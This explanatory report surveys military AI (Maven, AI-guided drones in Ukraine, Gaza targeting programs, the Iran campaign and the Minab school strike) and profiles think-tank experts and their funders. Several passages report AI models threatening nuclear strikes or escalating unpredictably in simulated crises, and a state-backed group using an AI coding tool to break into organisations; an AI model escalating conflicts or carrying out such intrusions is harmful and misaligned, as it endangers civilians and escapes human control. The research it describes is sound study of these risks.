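# Independent experts on military AI: who they are and what they agree on

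## Military uses of AI and the debate about their risks

Military AI means AI that armed forces or intelligence services use. Its uses range from logistics and satellite image analysis to hacking, choosing targets and steering weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) classifies these uses by whether a system takes a direct part in killing and how much it decides before a person steps in. Software that schedules truck repairs ranks low on both measures, while a weapon that finds and attacks people without supervision ranks high. Most of the public debate is about such weapons, although they are a small part of how armies use AI.

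Much of what the public knows about military AI comes from academics and from researchers at think tanks, organisations that study and try to influence public policy and are funded by governments, foundations, companies or private donors. These specialists disagree about how dangerous military AI is, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing something about how armed forces already use it.

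### The main uses

Intelligence analysis was an early military use of AI because cameras and satellites collect far more images than people can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to have software screen images first. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in pictures, draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

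A decision-support system goes a step further, recommending targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Project Maven produced one, the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers assemble a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners write a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders for particular units. Maven compresses several of these stages. On one screen, a user can pick a detected object, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people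 using Maven in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are easier than wars, so the ratio probably overstates the savings, but the software clearly reduces the number of staff needed.

An autonomous weapon goes further, selecting and attacking targets without human action once someone has activated it. The drones now flying in Ukraine show how hard this definition can be to apply. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, a small attack drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. The drone meets the definition if the computer picks the target, but not if the pilot has already chosen it and the computer only holds the course. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the firm that makes the Lupynis, says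 the technology allows either.

Cyber operations break into, spy on or disrupt computer networks, and AI can help find flaws in those networks and write code to exploit them. In November 2025 Anthropic, a frontier lab (one of the companies that build the most capable AI models), published its own account of attacks in which a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them.

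Public evidence of military AI use is thinnest for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The closest thing to a documented case comes from the United States. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, head of the think tank that published the report, write that policy keeps AI out of launch decisions while AI spreads through the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command, but they name no system. AI in the warning layer can still affect a launch decision, because a leader with minutes to decide depends on what that layer reports.

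### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Accounts of AI in recent wars include both confirmed and reported uses. Confirmed uses are those that the army, government or company concerned has acknowledged. Reported uses come from journalists, whose sources are usually anonymous, or from one side's allegations about the other.

The use of AI-guided weapons in Ukraine is well documented because Ukrainian makers and officials talk about it freely. NPR found dozens of Ukrainian units flying the Lupynis. The weapons' effectiveness is less certain, since the people who describe them often sell them. Azhnyuk, who said AI can make a fighter "10,000 times more effective", has a commercial interest in that claim. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones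 that a pilot steers to the end, and nobody has published a comparable share for AI-guided ones.

The main reason for putting AI on a drone is jamming. Both armies jam radio signals at the front, which cuts the link between drone and pilot and blocks satellite navigation. A drone that can recognise its target by camera can finish the flight alone. One specialist interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, still expected operators to stay for the medium term. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres unaided may develop an error on the way and then threaten civilians or its own side.

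Most of what is known about Russia's military use of AI comes from its opponents and outside analysts. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that Russia already sends AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia and that their target recognition makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). A Ukrainian air-defence colonel believes that Russia also plans its raids with AI, but nobody has confirmed this. *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, rightly presents it as his own assessment. Ukraine announced in September 2026 that several units were testing SPECTR, a decision-support system that anticipates Russian moves and drafts options for commanders.

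Gaza is the most contested case. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program, Lavender, that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, although the officers knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. A second program, The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings as targets, and a third alerted the army when a marked man had gone home to his family.

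The Israeli army confirms part of this. IDF (2024), a statement that the army last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that analysts use both Habsora and Lavender. It describes Habsora as a tool that suggests which objects deserve an analyst's attention, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. The army denies that either program selects targets. It says its rules require an analyst to examine every suggestion independently and a commander to approve every strike. The two accounts agree that a human being approved the strikes, but disagree about what that approval involved in the first weeks of the war. The army's description of its rules does not show how closely officers followed them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, concludes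 that nobody outside the army can fully check the reports unless it opens its systems.

Two further facts have firmer support, but neither shows how much AI contributed to targeting. The Israeli army said that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this figure as evidence of what AI contributed, but the total does not show how many of those targets a program first suggested. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence of an Israeli defence ministry unit using its cloud storage and AI services, and had cut off some of those services. The press allegations that led to the review concerned mass surveillance of phone calls. Microsoft searched its own business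 records and did not open the customer's files, so its finding cannot show whether the services played any part in targeting.

Officials have said more about AI's role in the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any other campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in a video that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he named no system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites other senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

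The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in Maven is less clear. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on interface that helps operators use Maven's other parts but does not itself recommend targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites press reports for the claim that Claude aided targeting in Iran, and finds that the real change was in the scale and pace of the strikes. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

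On the first day of the war two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In March, officials told the press that human error was the likely cause and new technology an unlikely one. By September the story had changed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, again unnamed, told reporters for Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) about a chain of failures:

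- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but had logged them in a system with no link to that database.
- Maven squeezed into several minutes the preparation of target lists that had once taken staff hours.
- The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.
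- Some personnel expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows a fault in its software. As of September, the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this reporting establishes that an AI system decided to hit a school. According to the officials, people moved a false entry through a fast process, and some of them trusted the software to catch it.

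### Four disputed risks

Specialists mainly debate the risks of competition between states, weapons that act without a human decision, faster escalation, and wider access to means of destruction.

Garcia (2026), a political scientist at Northeastern University, warns in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that because states keep their military AI secret, rivals assume the worst and rush to match what they imagine, and armies field systems before anyone has tested them enough. Those who want to move fast see the same rivalry but conclude that the side that waits will lose. Part of the dispute is whether "arms race", a build-up in which each side arms because the other does, is the right name for this rivalry.

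Critics object to autonomous weapons on principle, because a machine should never decide to take a life, and on practical grounds, because no one may be answerable when it errs. Jungherr and colleagues add, from research on automation, that the more a machine does, the harder its supervisor finds it to follow events and step in, so a human can be present but have very little control. Defenders reply that AI can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of Israel's conduct, counters that as Israeli bombs grew more accurate, they killed more people who were not the intended targets, because precision became a reason to bomb more often.

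Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. Garcia fears that AI shortens the time leaders have to think, and that models trained on past data behave unpredictably in a crisis unlike anything in that data. The most serious case she raises involves nuclear weapons. False alarms could become more likely, and a state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has a motive to fire early. Supporters of decision-support systems expect them to reduce guesswork by giving a better picture of the battlefield. Both effects could be real at once, which is one reason the debate is hard to settle.

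Fears about wider access to AI concern small groups more than armies, and centre on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An AI system that explains, troubleshoots and writes code might give a few people skills that once required a state. Sceptics answer that materials, equipment and laboratory practice are the harder part of making CBRN weapons, and that defenders can use the same AI tools.

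States have traditionally limited such dangers through arms control agreements, which restrict the kinds, numbers, spread or use of weapons and usually include some way to check compliance. AI fits this model poorly. Inspectors can count missiles, but much military AI is software that companies first wrote for civilian customers. A UN expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 without reaching a binding agreement, and Garcia notes that the group works by consensus, which makes breakthroughs hard. More than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it carries no penalty for violations. In November 2024, 165 states voted for a UN resolution on AI in the military domain and two voted against.

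### Why outside specialists matter

Governments and the public cannot easily judge these risks because armies classify the systems and companies own the code. Even the users may lack records of when they relied on AI. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, asked about a man killed in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that the command cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. In their foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner write that the US government has no dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems.

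Outside specialists fill part of the gap by piecing together public statements, leaks, satellite images and interviews, but their access is also uneven. CSIS could describe Maven in such detail partly because its researchers had seen unpublished Palantir documents. Readers of the explainer cannot inspect those documents and have to rely on the researchers' judgement, so it is fair to ask who the researchers are and who pays them.

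## Who the experts are and where they work

No degree or licence certifies expertise in military AI. The people who write about it include a former army sniper, a law professor who also works on compensation claims, and an engineer who began in nanotechnology. Job titles are a poor guide to what such people know. It is more useful to ask whether each person can judge strategy, law and ethics, cyber operations, the technology itself, or the practice of government. Hardly anyone can judge all five, so an expert on one question about military AI may be only a well-read amateur on another.

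### Strategists

Strategists study how states use force and how their rivals respond. Most hold doctorates in political science or a related subject. When a new weapon appears, they first ask what an opponent will do about it.

Michael Horowitz is a typical example. He has a Harvard doctorate in government and wrote a book on how military inventions spread between armies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Michael C. Horowitz*. He is a senior fellow at the Council, an American foreign-policy think tank, and directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. He was previously a deputy assistant secretary of defence.

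His central claim about autonomous weapons is that autonomy comes in degrees. He argued this in October 2026 with Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They write that people use the same words for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and for a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. Patriot batteries and the close-in guns on American warships, which date from the 1980s, already detect and fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could. A law against "autonomous weapons" that didn't specify the degree of autonomy could therefore ban defences that armies have relied on for forty years. Supporters of a ban can answer that laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, such as drivers' blood alcohol.

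Horowitz and Kahn also separate three decisions: to start an operation, to choose targets during it, and to use a particular weapon against a target. Decision-support systems such as Maven are used for the second, so Horowitz and Kahn do not count them as weapons.

Paul Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan, then led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His CNAS profile lists his two books on the subject, *Army of None* and *Four Battlegrounds*.

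In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez about what he calls a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because when one side shortens its reaction time, the other has to match it or lose, and each round leaves less room for a human decision. Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms have set off sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading, but in a war no one can call a halt. He expects the change to take decades. He also rejects the label "arms race" for American and Chinese spending, since AI takes only about 1 percent of the US defence budget, but he does fear a race in speed.

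Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, is interested in how machines would behave as strategists. He wrote *I, Warbot*, a book about artificial commanders, and advises the British Parliament's Defence Committee, according to RUSI's *Professor Kenneth Payne*. In his best-known recent work, he put three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) through 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of them, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Payne called the results sobering in *Shall we play a game?* (2026).

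Jacquelyn Schneider directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and previously taught at the US Naval War College, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hand Behind Unmanned*. She also co-authored an experiment that tested five language models in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024).

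Other specialists doubt how much such games prove. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set two AI players against each other in a border dispute between nuclear powers and expected the same result. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real crises, and favours concrete ones, such as a clash over Taiwan in 2030. Together, these experiments show that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the scenario. Strategists can judge whether a scenario is realistic, but those who run these games need a computer scientist to explain why a model reacts to it as it does.

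Schneider also studies why armies buy the machines they do. She and Julia Macdonald wrote *The Hand Behind Unmanned* to explain why the United States, with an arsenal made up mostly of remotely piloted aircraft, was so ill-prepared to support a war of small drones and loitering munitions in Ukraine. The CIA's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2026) quotes that question from the book. Schneider and Macdonald argue that beliefs inside the armed forces about technology and the value of sparing soldiers shaped the arsenal more than the technology itself did.

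James Johnson, who directs strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen and is a visiting scholar at Harvard, studies nuclear crises. His books include *AI and the Bomb* and *The AI Commander*. He worries more about AI that advises leaders than about AI that launches weapons. He argues that a decision-support system may distort leaders' perceptions or produce misleading signals, making miscalculation more likely even when only a human can order a launch. His university page lists advisory work for the Pentagon, the British defence ministry and NATO's nuclear planners.

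### Lawyers and students of norms

Lawyers and ethicists usually begin by asking who will be held responsible for a mistake. Rebecca Crootof, a professor at the University of Richmond School of Law, works on international law and on tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Much of her writing is about using law to limit the harm that new technology does, especially to civilians, according to Just Security's *Rebecca Crootof*.

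Her best-known proposal, "war torts", would require states to compensate the people they harm in war even when nobody has committed a crime. A war crime normally requires intent or recklessness, and there may be neither when a weapon malfunctions or a database is out of date. Under such a rule, families could claim compensation for the strike on the school in Minab without proving that any officer had acted criminally.

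Crootof also wants lawyers involved much earlier. In 2024 she became the first visiting scholar for ethical, legal and societal questions at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Writing in a personal capacity, she described the agency's growing effort to spot such problems at the earliest stage of development (Crootof 2024, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*). Few academic lawyers see military research that early.

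Some experts on the rules of war are political scientists. Ingvild Bode, professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, studies how military AI changes norms on the use of force, according to the university's *Ingvild Bode*. Norms are shared expectations about what is acceptable, and they can shift without anyone signing a treaty, so a lawyer who reads only treaties would miss the change. For example, if officers in several armies get used to approving a program's suggestion within seconds, a few seconds may come to be accepted as enough for proper human control.

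Vincent Boulanin, who has a doctorate in political science, directs the programme on governing AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He has briefed the UN Security Council and spoken several times before the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. His current project, which SIPRI's *Dr Vincent Boulanin* outlines, is based on the fact that armies and armed groups can misuse civilian research. He wants civilian AI researchers to consider that risk while they are still designing a system, before export controls or treaties apply. He told the broadcaster France 24 that the debate about autonomous weapons, which people once considered futuristic, is now "very tangible and real", a remark quoted in The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'*.

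Lawyers and ethicists also meet the people who build military robots. In October 2026 the University of Pennsylvania held a two-day conference on legal frameworks for armed robots. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Ethical and Legal Frameworks for Weaponized AI and Robotics* lists Ghost Robotics, which makes four-legged robots for military customers, as a host alongside the university's own centres.

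### Cyber specialists

People who study cyber operations tend to have trained as engineers or computer scientists, and many have worked for a government. They want to know whether a new tool helps the attacker or the defender more.

Andrew Lohn leads the CyberAI Project at CSET, which also follows the computer chips, money and algorithms behind AI, according to USCC's *Andrew Lohn* (2026). He has a doctorate in electrical engineering and worked in materials science and nanotechnology before turning to security at RAND, a large American research organisation. He joined the White House National Security Council staff under an arrangement with CSET, according to CSET's *Andrew Lohn*.

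In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected arguments about whether each part of a cyber operation favours attack or defence, and worked out how weaker and stronger AI would affect each argument. He found many answers rather than the single one others had looked for. This suits the field, because the same program can find a flaw for an intruder to exploit or an engineer to repair.

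Lohn is more alarmed in his later articles. After Anthropic disclosed the attacks carried out with its coding tool, he wrote that they threaten "defence in depth", the practice of stacking several protections so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. This works partly because each layer takes a human attacker time and patience, and a program that adapts and never tires needs much less of both. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the argument. In July 2026 he and his colleague Jessica Ji added that blocking access to advanced models cannot hold the threat off for long, and called for a long-term national strategy led by the federal government. CSET's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) summarises their argument.

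### The AI scientist and the general

Expertise is hardest to define for the two remaining groups, technologists and government practitioners, because each includes famous people who lack the other group's knowledge.

Technologists usually hold doctorates in computer science. Their first concern is whether a system will still do what its designers intended in conditions unlike those it was trained on. An AI scientist who knows nothing about war still counts as an expert on this question, because she can explain why a program that recognises tanks in summer may fail in snow, which most strategists cannot. She has no special insight into whether a commander would trust the program, or whether a rival would see its use as a threat.

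Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than ten years. He warns that small, cheap drones that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch thousands of them. Part of this is a technical claim that software can find and follow a human being and that copying it costs almost nothing. Russell is as well placed as anyone to make that claim. The rest is a military claim about whether such swarms would get past jamming and other defences, and his expertise in AI gives him no advantage there. Scharre, who does have military experience, told Rodriguez that most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots and did not really cooperate with one another, though he too expects swarms eventually. Russell has some knowledge of military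 matters from his many meetings with soldiers and diplomats, but he has more authority on the technical claim.

The practitioners are former officers, officials and diplomats. Many learned on the job, and they tend to ask whether an organisation can buy a system, test it, train people on it and take responsibility for the result. Emelia Probasco was a US Navy officer early in her career, deployed twice to the Indo-Pacific, and later wrote speeches for the head of the navy. At CSET she led research on how armed forces use AI. Her 2024 report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps is one source for the claim that Maven lets a small team do the targeting work of a far larger staff.

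She has also studied automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own eyes. In August 2026 she wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about what growing reliance on AI could do to military judgement, according to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). Probasco, then, thinks the tools work and that this is part of the danger. She is now a non-resident senior fellow at CSET, a looser affiliation usually held alongside a main job elsewhere, but CSET's *Emelia Probasco* lists no such job.

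Retired generals with no technical training have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to AI scientists, and Jack Shanahan comes close to this type. A career air force officer, he was the founding director of Project Maven and then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In June 2026 he was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, according to its report *AI on the Battlefield* (2026). He can judge how a staff behaves under pressure, what commanders ask of software and how slowly the Pentagon buys it. When he and Philip Reiner criticise the government's capacity to test AI, he draws on his own time in government. Any claim he made about how a particular model reasons would need support from someone else.

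People who know a project's details can also be overlooked because of their lower rank. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, is far less famous than Shanahan. But Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that Cukor ran the project from day to day and supplied much of the vision behind it.

Both the scientist and the general therefore count as experts, but only on some questions, and surveys often ask everyone the same ones. The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had 111 respondents, of whom 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President (one person could have worked in several). Most are practitioners, so their views on whether ministries are ready for AI deserve a good deal of weight. The median respondent's best guess was that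 artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, would arrive in 2032, but experience in the State Department does little to prepare someone to make that forecast.

### Specialists in China and India

Nearly all the specialists described so far work in the United States or Britain, and the English-language debate seldom includes those who work elsewhere. China has its own specialists. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2020, she and John Allen, a retired American general, argued that the two countries should work together to reduce the risks of military AI. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humans must keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. By the categories used for Western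 specialists, Fu is a practitioner and Zeng is a technologist. Neither works for a frontier lab, but the Chinese state runs both of their institutions.

India's most influential figure in this field is Amandeep Singh Gill, a diplomat with a doctorate from King's College London. He chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons when it first met in 2017. The next year, still under Gill, the group agreed on a set of principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. He later became the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS* describes India's role in that first meeting and calls for the country to lead again, now that the group has finished its latest round without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

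### The main centres

Most of these people work at, or write for, one of about a dozen centres, which do rather different things.

CNAS and RAND write largely for American officials. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), a typical example, treats AI warfare as already here and focuses on how the Pentagon should handle it. RAND employs engineers as well as social scientists, and its newer work looks further ahead. With Perry World House, it commissioned papers on a possible race towards artificial general intelligence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a summary by the British peace group Salisbury CND, reports that some contributors thought traditional arms control unsuited to the problem and proposed an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

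CSET's strength is patient research on documents. For a February 2026 report, its researchers went through thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024 to see what kinds of AI it wanted to buy. Anyone who reads Chinese can check this evidence, unlike an interview with an unnamed official. CSET also has a cyber group, described in its *CyberAI*, that includes specialists on how AI systems fail.

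The Council on Foreign Relations and Perry World House bring scholars together with officials. Perry World House held a conference on AI and international politics in October 2025. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck say earlier conversations there led to the international declaration on responsible military use of AI. Both are at Penn, so they are describing their own institution's influence, but Horowitz's move between Penn and the Pentagon makes the claim plausible. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank headed by Reiner, also connects officials with technical people, and it ran the survey of 111 practitioners.

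The European centres lean more towards arms control. SIPRI says its researchers cover AI in conventional, cyber and nuclear forces, and how law and export controls might limit the risks. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva supplies research to the diplomats who negotiate there. The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH, its German initials) combines political and natural science. RUSI in London is closer to the armed forces and publishes on both cyber operations and nuclear strategy. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua holds unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. In these talks, specialists can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to discuss.

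The number of centres makes the field look larger than it is. Bode, for example, is also a fellow of UNIDIR (UNIDIR, *Ingvild Bode*) and an associate fellow of RUSI (RUSI, *Ingvild Bode*). Kahn writes with both Horowitz and Probasco. Bode, Payne, Johnson and Boulanin have all been members or advisers of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up. Reports from Aberdeen, London, Stockholm and Denmark that reach similar conclusions may therefore not have reached them independently.

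## What makes an expert independent

People who write about military AI often call themselves independent, but few of them are independent of everybody. In debates about AI the word usually means that the expert does not work for a frontier lab, and nearly all the strategists, lawyers and cyber specialists in this field meet that standard. An expert can meet it and still live on Pentagon contracts, or owe her post to a foundation with firm views about AI. Five questions bring out most of these ties:

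- Who employs the expert?
- Who funds the employer, or the particular study?
- Whose permission does the expert need to see data, documents or AI models?
- Has the expert held government office, or does she hope to?
- What did the institution's founders set it up to achieve?

Experts are often independent by one measure but not by another. Paul Scharre does not work for an AI lab, but he used to work for the Pentagon, and his think tank, CNAS, takes money from Google and arms makers. Rebecca Crootof is a university professor, but a Pentagon agency made her a visiting scholar, which let her watch military research at an early stage.

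### RAND and its government clients

RAND gets very little of its money from the labs and a great deal from the armed forces. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year. The air force, the army, the Secretary of War's office, and other national security agencies paid $184.9 million, or 39 percent. The Department of Homeland Security paid another $58.3 million, bringing the combined share to 52 percent. Private companies paid $2.9 million, less than 1 percent.

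Some of RAND's clients have a direct stake in military AI, including the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. RAND's list of clients with at least $100,000 of work includes Microsoft's Dutch arm but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025) ranks RAND 99th among US government contractors, with $171.0 million of its $262.9 million in contract revenue coming from defence.

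RAND runs four federally funded research and development centres, private institutions that the government sponsors over the long term to analyse its problems. RAND's *About NSRD* lists their sponsors as the air force, the army, Homeland Security and, for the fourth centre, a group that includes the Secretary of War's office, the Joint Staff and the military intelligence agencies.

RAND says that it does not advocate particular policies, and that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. It also says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays. Even if all of this is true, clients can still have a good deal of influence, because choosing the question rules out some of the answers. An air force that pays for a study of AI in targeting will probably ask how to use it well, and is much less likely to ask whether to use it at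 all. So the gaps to look for in RAND's work are questions that no one commissioned it to study.

### Arms makers, technology firms and one large foundation

CNAS has a more mixed set of donors. According to its donor list for the year to September 2023, Northrop Grumman, an air force office and a foundation called Open Philanthropy each gave $500,000 or more. Lockheed Martin and RTX, two other large arms makers, each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, as did Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Google's charitable arm gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Together, the four technology companies gave between $550,000 and about $1.25 million. Google and Meta build frontier models, so a CNAS analyst who writes about regulating the labs works for an organization that has taken money from two of them.

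Arms makers matter more as funders over a longer period. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, an entry in a database run by a conservative research group, reports that between 2019 and 2023 the think tank received $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors, $4.0 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments.

CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its work, takes no institutional positions and does not lobby. On its fundraising page, however, it tells corporate partners that they gain access to its experts and "shape strategic policy conversations". This may mean only that they are invited to a dinner, but CNAS offers it in return for money, and an arms maker would presumably not pay unless it expected the conversations to have some effect.

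CSET depends far more on a single donor. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the founding grant of January 2019, which provided $55 million over five years under a programme called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A further $8 million followed, and about two years after the centre opened, CSET announced that its main funder had raised the total to more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It does not build AI or weapons, but it does hold that advanced AI could be very dangerous, a view reflected in the programme's name.

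The same foundation has supported several centres that look separate. Besides its large gift to CNAS, it paid for a CNAS working group on the risks of military AI, with a $101,187 grant that Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* dates to September 2021. CSET, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, also donated to CNAS. RAND thanks a charitable trust for an unrestricted gift that Coefficient Giving recommended. A foundation can support good work in many places, and most of these centres have other donors. Still, when CNAS, CSET and RAND all warn about the same danger, their agreement is weaker evidence because they share a donor, as well as staff and co-authors.

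People move between these institutions too. Jason Matheny ran the research agency of the American intelligence services before he became the first head of CSET, as Open Philanthropy noted when it made its second grant. He now runs RAND. Past government jobs are easy to check because biographies list them. An analyst's hope of a future government job is harder to check and may matter more, because someone who wants to join the next administration has a reason to avoid proposals that officials think are naive.

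### When a campaign group pays

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI funded and was a partner in two prominent 2026 publications on AI and security.

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 practitioners with funding from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that they alone are responsible for the analysis, and they thank Hamza Chaudhry of FLI for his support. Several of their questions are close to FLI's concerns, such as how likely AI is to kill more than 10 million people and how much risk of that kind society should accept. A majority of respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50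 years below 1 percent. That is a modest reason to trust the survey, since a campaign group that controlled the results might have preferred a higher figure. FLI's funding may still have affected the choice of questions, because a survey with a different sponsor might have asked about other problems, such as faulty target databases.

The other is the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops that the federation and FLI held together and that more than 300 people attended. Chaudhry appears in its acknowledgements too, next to FLI's executive director. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the federation in 1945, and it has its own mission of preventing global catastrophes. Its report describes three views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but manageable technology, and that it may lead to autonomous systems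 beyond human control. It analyses risk mainly through the last two, on the grounds that global risks are most visible there. That choice is defensible in a report on global risks, but it means that the sceptical view has little influence on the analysis.

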